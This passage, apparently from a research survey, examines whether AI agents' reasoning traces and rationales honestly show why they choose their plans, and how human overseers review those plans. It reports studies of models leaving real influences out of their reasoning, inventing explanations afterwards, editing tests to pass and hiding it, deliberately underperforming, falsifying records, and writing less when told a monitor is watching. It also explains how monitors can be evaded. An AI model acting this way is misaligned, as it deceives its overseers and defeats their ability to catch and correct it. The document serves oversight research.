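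The faithfulness rate is the share of cases kept in step 3 that pass step 4. Cases where the hint had no effect don't count, because a faithful explanation need not cite a hint the model didn't use.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint it used to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left it out tended to be longer than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

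Young used the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions, and some of the models dated from early 2026. Overall, they acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 cases, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it had almost no relationship to model size. The kind of hint made a large difference, but so did the method of judging the traces:

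| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords, then a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

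The keyword method accepts any trace that mentions the professor. Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, so a trace could fail if it mentioned the professor but then presented the answer as worked out independently. For hints about expert opinion, the stricter standard lowers the share of traces that pass from nearly all to barely more than half. An overseer would want that standard, because a statement like "a comment recommends B, but I'll compare the libraries on their merits" would reassure her even though it was false.

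DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version of the experiment and 39% in Chen's, but the new figures don't show that models have become more honest. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Which types of hint models acknowledged more often is probably more informative than the percentages. Models were least likely to acknowledge deferring to an expert or to their own supposed earlier answer, and both come up constantly in a planner's work.

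Some of the apparent omissions may be noise. Young ran each version of a question once, and a model that gives several answers similar probabilities may switch between them by chance. With three wrong options, a random switch to a wrong answer lands on the hinted one a third of the time. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that identical prompts can produce different answers and different explanations, so a single run is weak evidence about faithfulness.

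The test will also yield fewer cases to judge as models improve, because it works only when a hint changes the answer. In Young's experiment, hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. A model that ignores every hint would yield no cases, but it might still leave other influences out of its reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's recent system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models) include a score for unfaithful thinking. The scores still show some unfaithful thinking, though less in the more powerful models.

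*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks with no added hints. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, though not perfectly so. Barez and colleagues describe a related problem called silent error correction. For example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to find the perimeter without mentioning the change. The correct value must have come from computation outside the text.

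### The trace and the answer

Young also searched the traces and final answers separately for keywords. On average, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they recognise internally. A more benign explanation is that the prompt asked for one option, and a short answer has little room for anything else.

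Either way, an overseer who sees only the final answer misses most of the acknowledgements. This is a practical problem with agents built on commercial models, because the provider may return only a summary of the trace or none at all. The rationale an orchestrator attaches to its plan is ordinary output, so it is closer to the answer in this experiment than to the trace.

She could ask the orchestrator why it chose B, but an experiment in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that she shouldn't rely on the reply. The researchers asked three models for lists that almost always included Einstein, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Then they inserted a reason for leaving him out at the start of the model's reasoning trace. Some reasons were mild, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. Others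 were hostile, such as that he was human and the model hated humans. Afterwards, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

The table covers 50 such lists, with 100 attempts per model at each in every condition.

| Model | Included the expected item: normally / mild reason / hostile reason | Gave the planted reason when asked: mild / hostile |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% / 43.6% / 26.4% | 35.3% / 5.1% |
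| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% / 7.1% / 8.1% | 70.9% / 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% / 13.9% / 7.8% | 14.2% / 1.0% |

The planted reasons clearly changed the lists, but the models rarely gave the hostile reason when asked. Instead, they gave other reasons, such as having aimed for a diversity of fields. These reasons were fabricated, because the researchers know what caused the omission.

The rates make DeepSeek-R1 look somewhat worse than it was. Hao and colleagues report asking the follow-up question in every run with a planted reason, including those where the model had listed the item and had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 left the item out in only 56.4% of runs with a mild reason. If all its admissions came from those runs, it admitted the reason in about 63% of them. The same correction would raise its rate for hostile reasons to only about 7%.

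A model may also find it harder to disclose an artificial reason than one it produced itself. But the result still counts against auditing an agent by interviewing it, because in these runs the trace plainly contained the real reason and the explanation given afterwards usually did not. An overseer with access to the trace should read it before questioning the agent.

### When the model has to write to think

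In 2025, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues published the main reply to the pessimistic results, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. As Li and colleagues summarise it, they distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it, and argue that a monitor must be able to detect the problem it is looking for, which doesn't require a fully faithful trace.

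The hint test uses questions that a model can often answer without writing anything, so the model's reasoning trace can have no effect on its answer. But if a harmful action takes more consecutive reasoning steps than the model can perform internally, the model has to write some of them down, where a monitor can find them.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) divides tasks according to whether a model can do the steps in parallel or must do them in sequence. For sequential tasks, its theorem implies that no training method can compress the reasoning into a few words or a few internal steps. But the paper also lists work that a model should manage in a single pass, including classification and routing. An orchestrator that decides which worker gets a task is doing routing, and choosing B because a comment recommends it is no harder.

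Current models can do quite a lot without a reasoning trace. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports what happened when researchers turned off the built-in reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and gave it problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition:

| Condition | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Built-in reasoning off | 39.4% |
| Built-in reasoning off, and the prompt asks for written steps in the answer | 60.6% |
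| Model has to write its reasoning into a tool call | 84.8% |
| The same, with instructions to deliberate as much as possible | 93.9% |

The argument still holds in part. Writing out its reasoning more than doubled the model's success rate, so the text helped it solve the harder problems. But the model solved 39.4% of the problems with its trace switched off, and these competition problems are much harder than deciding to edit a test. It may have written some working in those answers, in which case that figure overstates what it can do without writing. OpenAI also says the set of tasks that GPT-6 Astra can complete without a reasoning trace is "greatly expanded".

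Even when a model must write out its reasoning, the text may not mean what it appears to mean. Davies and Bearman describe two ways this can happen. The model may need the extra computation that producing more text allows, while the text doesn't reflect that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words, which is called steganography. Researchers test for steganography by paraphrasing the reasoning. If the model does worse with the paraphrase, the original wording contained information a reader couldn't see.

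A trace can also have gaps. *Ceiling of a Task* points out that a model may jump between two written steps that only a long calculation could connect. A reader can't check the second step quickly, because that would mean redoing the calculation. For example, an orchestrator might write "twelve modules use the parser" and then "so B is the safer choice". Both sentences are readable, but they don't show how the orchestrator got from the first to the second.

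A developer can roughly test how far the necessity argument applies to her planner by running it on the same requests with and without the reasoning trace and comparing the plans. Where the plans stay the same, the planner didn't need the trace to choose them, so the argument gives no assurance that the trace contains the real reasons. The test is imperfect because a planner without a trace can still reason in the text of the plan, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did better when it could write steps in its answer.

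### Explanations that help with prediction

The tests so far look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead asked whether explanations are useful. If an explanation reflects how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict the model's decisions in similar cases.

They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and each model answered and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then saw a similar case that differed in at most two details, such as the patient's age, and guessed what the first model would answer. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the normalized simulatability gain:

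$$NSG = \frac{Acc_{\text{with}} - Acc_{\text{without}}}{1 - Acc_{\text{without}}}$$

$Acc_{\text{with}}$ and $Acc_{\text{without}}$ are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanations. The gain is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, errors fall from 30% to 20%, so the gain is one third. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations add more errors than they remove.

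Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11.0% to 36.5% across 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations.

Any sensible explanation might help, whichever model wrote it. A control experiment tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. In the other families, the models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. The models' explanations therefore do seem to contain some information about their decisions that other models can't provide, but most of the benefit comes from information that another competent model could have supplied.

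Despite the average gain, between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. A reader of the explanation would have expected it to continue straight again. Explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes.

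Barez and colleagues are more pessimistic in a paper that shares a co-author, Noah Siegel, with this one. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning treat it as a way of interpreting the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so. They accept that written reasoning helps people communicate with models and find errors, but they want researchers to stop treating it as sufficient for interpreting a model without separate causal checks.

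The two papers are compatible because they answer different questions. Reading an orchestrator's rationales will probably help an overseer predict which libraries it will generally pick. But when she is deciding whether to approve one risky plan, she needs that plan's rationale to be true, and she can't infer that from an average gain of a third. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case, and that they don't know how it relates to models that have an incentive to mislead.

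### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for evidence beyond what the model writes. Li and colleagues tried this with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that was analysing code for security flaws. Their probes used the activations to detect whether the model's reasoning identified a vulnerability. But a classifier given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have been detecting only what the model had just read.

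They then removed the part of the activations the probe had picked out, which changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random parts of the same size. The signal appears to have some effect on the verdict, though the margin is modest. Such an experiment still comes much closer than a probe to showing what an overseer wants to know.

When researchers gave a model hints from an authority, 73% of the traces they selected mentioned the hint. They then copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, looking for a place in the network where this would restore the original answer. None of seven tests found one that held up. A trace can therefore mention the real influence even when researchers cannot confirm how that influence worked.

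A more ambitious method appears in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. They introduce the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an internal state would tend to make the model produce, now or later. For each layer $\ell$ of the network, they calculate how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ affects the final layer, and average this over many positions in a thousand different texts. The result is a matrix $J_\ell$. The reading for a particular moment is

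$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for each word or word fragment, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many texts picks out what the model is generally disposed to put into words, rather than what it is about to write.

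When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code that contained a bug, the lens showed that the model had detected it. When the model read suspicious search results, the lens showed that it had identified hidden instructions intended to hijack it. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's output contained no explicit mention of such things. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

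This is potentially a direct check for omissions. A researcher could read the lens when the orchestrator writes "because it supports more date formats". If "engineer" and "prefers" ranked near the top, she would have grounds to suspect that the comment influenced the choice. She would still have to suppress those representations and see whether the choice changed, since a model can represent a fact without acting on it. Gurnee and colleagues did this in some of their tests. For instance, when they suppressed representations associated with recognising a test, the model could show harmful tendencies it had otherwise concealed.

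The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. It is designed to find what the model could put into words, which excludes most of the model's processing, so it might miss a bias that the model cannot report. An overseer also needs the model's weights to use the lens, so she would depend on the provider for a commercial model.

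### From a single model to a planner

All these experiments test single models, mostly on questions with a few possible answers. The results apply to a planner only if the model that chose the plan also wrote the rationale, because another agent could only guess at the reasons. The planner's decision must also resemble the ones in the experiments. But a plan is free text with many possible versions, and Mayne and colleagues describe extending their measure to free text as an open problem.

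The influences on a planner also come from more sources. Young's prompts contained one question and one hint, whereas an orchestrator may have read thousands of lines of code and dozens of reports from workers before it decides. For a robot's planner, the influence may be visual, such as which cup is nearest the camera. Young included a hint of roughly this kind by moving the wrong answer to the top of the list. It produced only 186 cases, and he excluded them from the comparison of hints, partly because the hint added no words for his keyword search to find. It is therefore largely untested how well robots report visual influences on their plans.

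The hint test is easy to apply to an orchestrator, as long as the developer repeats each condition. Suppose she runs the orchestrator 20 times with the engineer's comment and 20 times without it. It chooses library B in 18 of the runs with the comment and 5 of those without. The comment then accounts for about 13 of the 18 choices, assuming it never steered the orchestrator away from B, though she can't tell which 13. If only 4 of the 18 rationales mention the comment, at least 9 omit it even though it changed the choice.

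These numbers are invented, but a developer could run this experiment in an afternoon, without access to the model's weights or its trace. It tests only the effect of the engineer's comment. If the orchestrator also favours whichever library comes first in the documentation, the developer won't find out until she thinks to change the order.

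## When the overseen model writes the text itself

A researcher who plants a hint knows what influenced the model, so she can tell when its rationale leaves the hint out. The overseer of a working agent rarely knows this, and has to judge whether the orchestrator had a bad reason for its plan mostly from text the orchestrator wrote. Even if the plan, the rationale and the reasoning trace all agree, that is weak evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones, because the same model wrote all three.

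An auditor has a similar problem with a company's accounts, so she compares them with bank statements, which the company didn't write. An overseer can likewise check what an agent says it did against the list of changed lines, but has no outside record of why the orchestrator chose library B.

A clean trace, meaning one with no sign of a bad motive, is reassuring only if a planner with a bad motive would probably have written something else. Suppose that 10% of plans have a bad motive behind them, and that harmless plans always come with clean traces. If the planner writes down its bad motives 90% of the time, the chance that a plan with a clean trace has a bad motive is

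$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.011$$

If the planner writes them down only 20% of the time, the chance is 0.082, and the overseer learns very little from reading the trace. These figures are invented.

### Three sources of error

In the library example, the orchestrator chose B because of an engineer's comment but wrote that B supports more formats. At least three things could have produced that rationale:

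| Source of error | What happened | What would help to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-knowledge | the comment affected the choice without leaving anything the orchestrator could put into words | deleting the comment and running the orchestrator again |
| Training that rewards agreeable text | graders preferred rationales about technical merit, so the orchestrator writes them whatever the cause | comparing versions of the model from before and after that training |
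| Deliberate shaping | the orchestrator left out the comment because an overseer would read the rationale | comparing runs whose prompts do and don't mention an overseer |

The rationale is the same in all three cases, so the overseer can't tell them apart by reading it. "Deliberate" here means that the text changes depending on its expected reader in a way that hides something. It doesn't imply that the model has anything like a human intention.

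Hint tests show that models omit real influences, but usually not why they omit them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case where the reason is unclear. Testers changed the prompts for a set of health questions in a way that shifted how often Astra gave each answer. Astra's traces gave reasons that looked independent of the change, which made its influence hard to detect. This looks like limited self-knowledge, because a model may be unable to report a small shift in probabilities. But Astra's final answers cited the influence more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra could sometimes report it.

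Models can increasingly reason without writing, which leaves more room for influences they don't report. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured which competition maths problems Astra could solve half the time with no written reasoning. It found a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model encountered some of the problems in training.

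Schulz (2025) proposes a way to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer would show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities without its reasoning trace, and that a monitor can detect any it gains by using one. The more a model can do without writing out its reasoning, the harder it is to show the first part.

### How grading can remove the evidence

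In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point when the tests pass and loses 1 point when the grader finds talk of cheating in its trace. On a hard bug, an honest fix makes the tests pass 30% of the time, while changing the value the test expects always makes them pass.

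| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tries to fix the parser | 0.3 |
| Edits the test and writes about it | 0 |
| Edits the test and doesn't write about it | 1 |

The developer added the penalty to discourage cheating, but the model now scores highest by cheating and leaving it out of the trace. Learning to leave out a sentence is also much easier for the model than learning to fix hard bugs.

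Baker and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks where it could earn the reward by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model monitored the reasoning traces and often caught the cheating, because the first model wrote down its intention to cheat. The researchers then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. After enough of this training, the model stopped writing down its intention but still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor mostly missed it. A developer who saw only that alarms were falling might have thought the model was becoming more honest.

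Training can affect the trace even when no grader reads it. The same weights produce the trace and the output, so a model that learns not to admit shortcuts in its output may also stop mentioning them in its trace. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, notes that researchers have observed this kind of spillover. Redwood also points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones. This could pass a habit of leaving things out from one model to the next.

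Rewarding results can also distort the reasoning itself. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) says that a model with generally well-behaved thoughts can learn to bend them towards its objective if developers train it hard enough on very difficult goals.

Astra's system card gives a mild example from coding tasks that can't be completed without breaking a constraint. Sol was more explicit that its workaround bypassed the constraint, while Astra often described its own as normal modularization (dividing code into separate parts). OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate but is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning. Either way, an overseer who reads "move the date check into its own module" may see nothing to question.

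### Keeping graders away from the trace

OpenAI's policy is to reward results and leave the trace unsupervised. Pachocki explains that this gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its trace. He says OpenAI hid the traces of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise the traces. This is awkward for outside overseers, who can't read the traces partly because of the policy that helps keep the traces candid.

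The policy is difficult to follow in practice. OpenAI scanned its past training runs and found that graders had accidentally been given access to traces during the training of several recent models. According to Redwood Research, the affected grader handled 1.5% of the attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

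OpenAI concluded that its accident probably had no substantial effects. The graders' access to the traces had no easily measured effect on their scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. Redwood mostly agrees, and its reviewer says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

However, the review describes a serious problem that both checks could have missed. Suppose the model mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. Since 1.5% of attempts were affected, that would be 15 attempts in a million, too few to show up in either measurement. But training runs are so large that even this rare penalty might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood's reviewer puts the chance that the accident suppressed something concerning at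 perhaps 3%. If the model did stop mentioning the goal, the overseer would lose an early warning, but a monitor could probably still catch the model planning a harmful action, because the training had penalised only talk of goals.

### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, there was good reason to think models couldn't shape their traces well. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests on 13 models. Each task paired a benchmark question with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. The share of traces that followed the instruction, called the controllability score, ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote that they were failing to comply and then continued to fail.

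Controllability also fell when models reasoned for longer. In one small open-weight model, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, which suggested that further training might even help oversight. OpenAI warned that it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

They didn't stay low for long. The table shows the results that OpenAI published in September for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

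| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Short traces are easier to control, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the overall scores from March. But the comparison between the three models accounts for length, and AISI also found a large increase in its own test, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra.

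In one example, testers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about something else. Its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk, a mug and dust in the air, and it answered correctly. An overseer would notice that this trace was useless, but she would have much more trouble spotting the problem with a trace that gave a sensible justification unrelated to the actual decision.

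This time, controllability rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why, but it is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct grading pressure on the traces. If that is right, avoiding such pressure isn't enough to stop a model from learning to control its trace.

Controllability measures what a model can do when asked. To find out how much Astra's text reveals without being asked, OpenAI used Sol as a monitor and gave it the trace, the actions or both. Astra's trace revealed less than Sol's at most trace lengths. Its trace and actions together also generally revealed less, but its actions alone revealed more. Most of the drop in what the trace revealed came from shorter traces, including empty ones, that omitted or weakened the evidence. Among longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained for destructive actions and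 some of the health questions.

The clearest evidence of deliberate shaping comes from a test in which OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server, something the model rarely did on its own. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack. When the prompt said that such a monitor was present, but didn't tell Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some of the successful attacks had no trace. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught every successful attack.

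Mentioning a monitor didn't always have this effect. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor reading the trace detected the underperformance about equally often whether or not the prompt mentioned monitoring. But when testers told Astra to evade detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's.

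OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings are "largely based on adversarial evaluations", in which testers tell the model to evade monitoring. A model that can hide its reasoning when told to may never do so otherwise. But monitorability also fell in tests without such instructions, and Astra shortened its traces in the decoy test when the prompt merely mentioned a monitor.

OpenAI also says Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding tasks, 34 of Astra's runs were flagged for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. The published examples involve visible actions, such as using a service's secret credential without permission, so Astra probably did behave better. But a model whose text reveals less could also be flagged less often, and the count doesn't measure how much of the difference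 comes from that.

OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra could hide one line of reasoning inside text about something else, which is the most reassuring result. Testers gave it a coding task and a secret maths problem that took 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor looking for irrelevant maths always noticed it. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely limited to harmful tasks that don't need written reasoning.

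That may be too optimistic. The testers had told the monitor what to look for, and the written reasoning that a harmful task requires may look innocent. An orchestrator planning to weaken a set of tests could list which modules each test covers, as a careful engineer would, without ever writing down what the list was for.

Some of the public concern about Astra was over its architecture. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) describes OpenAI's use of recurrent depth, which *The Information* had reported first. A model with recurrent depth passes its data through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything, so it can do more reasoning that never appears in the trace. Studies have found that such models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which gives other companies a reason to copy the design.

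OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. The system card refers only to "architectural changes" and says OpenAI is quite confident that they don't explain the rise in controllability. It adds that controllability has risen along with the ability to work without a reasoning trace. But recurrent depth could plausibly increase that ability too, so this evidence isn't conclusive. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique much further.

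### What a hierarchy changes

All these tests concern a single model. In a hierarchical agent, the planner also has to write instructions that an executor can use. This limits how misleading the instructions can be, but not how misleading the planner's rationale can be. If the planner writes "fix the currency parser" when its goal requires a new date parser, the executor will probably work on the wrong parser.

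This protection is weaker when the planner and executor come from the same model, as they do in π0.5. Two copies of a model have learned the same habits, so the text between them can leave out anything both would fill in the same way. Suppose that training often rewarded the model for making tests pass by any means. As the orchestrator, it writes "get the date tests passing". As the worker, it may carry out that instruction by changing a test's expected value, whereas a developer reading the same words would expect a fix to the parser.

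In this case, the instruction contains no code and the orchestrator hasn't concealed anything. Even a faithful trace might omit the assumption, because the orchestrator never had to choose between the two readings. So far this is only an argument, because researchers don't seem to have measured how often such omissions happen in real hierarchical agents.

A developer could test whether her instructions leave something important open by also giving them to workers built from another company's model. If the task is to fix a parser bug, and her usual workers edit the tests while the others repair the parser, then the instructions left a gap that her usual workers filled in a way she didn't expect. She would need to repeat the comparison on easier bugs to check that her usual workers weren't just worse at repairing parsers.

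A hierarchy also exposes more of the text to training. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Pachocki gives this as one reason OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on traces. An orchestrator's instructions and rationales are ordinary output, so graders may read them even if they never see the trace. The policy therefore protects less of an orchestrator's reasoning as more of that reasoning takes place in messages with its workers.

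### What might help

Keeping graders away from traces takes little computation, but developers need software to detect accidental exposure. They also give up a tempting way to penalise bad reasoning. It is still worth doing because grading the trace can destroy evidence. However, it addresses only one cause of misleading text, and it didn't prevent Astra's controllability from rising.

Developers can also make the model write longer traces. Many of Astra's traces revealed less because they were short, so longer ones should recover some of the evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a related option, which is to run a smaller model for longer to get similar performance with more readable reasoning. OpenAI calls the cost of the extra computation a "monitorability tax". For a coding agent that works for days, the extra computation mainly costs money,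 but a robot's planner that has to issue a command every second may not have time for it.

The same OpenAI research found that asking the model follow-up questions helped monitors, but the model writes those answers too. In tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs. When the testers asked about this, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld corrections. OpenAI also prompted Astra to be more monitorable on coding tasks, but this didn't seem to work.

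Activations provide evidence that, unlike the model's text, wasn't written for a reader. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes OpenAI using activation classifiers alongside trace monitoring, in a set of controls with substantial overhead. There is less evidence that activations can expose a false rationale. In Li and colleagues' experiment on code vulnerabilities, probes did only about as well as a classifier that read the text. Customers using a commercial model would also depend on the provider, as with the Jacobian lens. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* quotes OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak as writing that monitoring the trace "has no good substitute now".

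To reduce shared assumptions, a developer can use different models for the planner and executor. An executor with different training is less likely to interpret a vague instruction exactly as the planner would, so omissions should show up more often as failures or questions. This may take little extra work in coding systems, since Cursor already chooses a model for each role. It would take more in a robot like π0.5, whose builders would have to train a second model.

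But different models may still share many assumptions. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from other models helped predict the GPT-5 family's decisions almost as much as the family's own explanations did, which suggests that different models often give similar reasons. Changing the worker also does not make the orchestrator's rationale more accurate.

A third model could also restate each instruction, with the worker receiving only the restated version. This would remove any hidden meaning that depended on the exact wording. OpenAI saw no hidden encoding in Astra, so for now restating would mostly be a precaution. It requires an extra model call for each message, and each restatement could lose a file name or change a number.

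An ordinary paraphrase wouldn't remove a shared assumption either, because "make the date tests pass" and "get the date tests passing" both leave open whether the tests may be edited. The third model would have to write something like "repair the parser so that the date tests pass, and don't change the expected values". That would help prevent the test from being edited, but the overseer would then have to check whether she agreed with the condition the third model had added.

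The best detection rates in Astra's system card came from monitors that read the actions as well as the trace. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage OpenAI's internal services, Astra almost never evaded a specialised monitor that could see everything. Such monitoring depends on the agent being unable to falsify the record, and OpenAI's agents did falsify it during their attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

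Actions help the overseer much less when the harm looks like an ordinary mistake. When Astra and Sol deliberately answered the dangerous-knowledge questions wrongly, the first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost none of it, even with the full record. A wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have given the right one. Similarly, when an orchestrator writes a mediocre plan, its overseer can see that the plan is mediocre but not whether the orchestrator could have written a better one.

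## How well people review an agent's written plans

The overseer has to notice what is wrong with a plan before the worker acts on it, even if the orchestrator states its plan and rationale accurately, the worker follows its instructions, and she receives all the text in clear English. Whether she notices depends on what she knows, how long she has been reading, and how many other agents are waiting for her approval.

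### What accurate text gives a reader

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, say an operator needs situation awareness. In Endsley's account, this means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) turn this into three levels of transparency for agents in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*. The last column of the table below gives invented examples from the edited-test case.

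| Level | What the overseer learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | what the agent is doing now | "Editing the date tests." |
| 2 | why it is doing that | "The parser looks like the source of the fault." |
| 3 | what it will do next and what it expects to happen | "Fix the date parser, then run the tests. Only the parser file should change." |

A rationale belongs to level 2, and a plan belongs to level 3 because it lists actions the agent hasn't taken yet. But many plans cover only half of level 3 because they omit the expected result. In the table, the expected result is the sentence about the parser file.

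The levels can't replace one another. In the edited-test case, only an accurate level 1 message from the worker would have exposed the edit.

Li, Chiossi and colleagues recommend giving people more level 2 and 3 information while an agent is planning or when the task is unfamiliar, and short level 1 messages while it is acting, because too much text overloads people. They also warn that transparency doesn't guarantee awareness, which depends on attention and the task's other demands.

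### Approving a plan before it runs

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to work with an assistant that wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now obsolete. The researchers chose six everyday tasks, three with flawed plans and three with correct ones. About half the participants had to accept the plan unchanged, while the rest could add, delete, split or rewrite steps. In each of these groups, about half could check and correct every action during execution.

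All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The trust figures below come from those who couldn't edit the plan, and the ranges cover the groups with and without checks during execution.

| Task | Plan's score out of 5 | Trusted the plan | Correct results with no human involvement | Average score when people could edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 80–89% | 0% | 2.3–2.4 |
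| Repay a credit card | 3 | 79–89% | 78% | 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90–97% | 44% | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94–97% | 95% | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | 5 | 84–87% | 98% | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 4.6–4.7 |

Averaged over the tasks, about 87% of these participants trusted the plans, whether the plans were flawed or correct, so their trust was almost no use for distinguishing good plans from bad ones.

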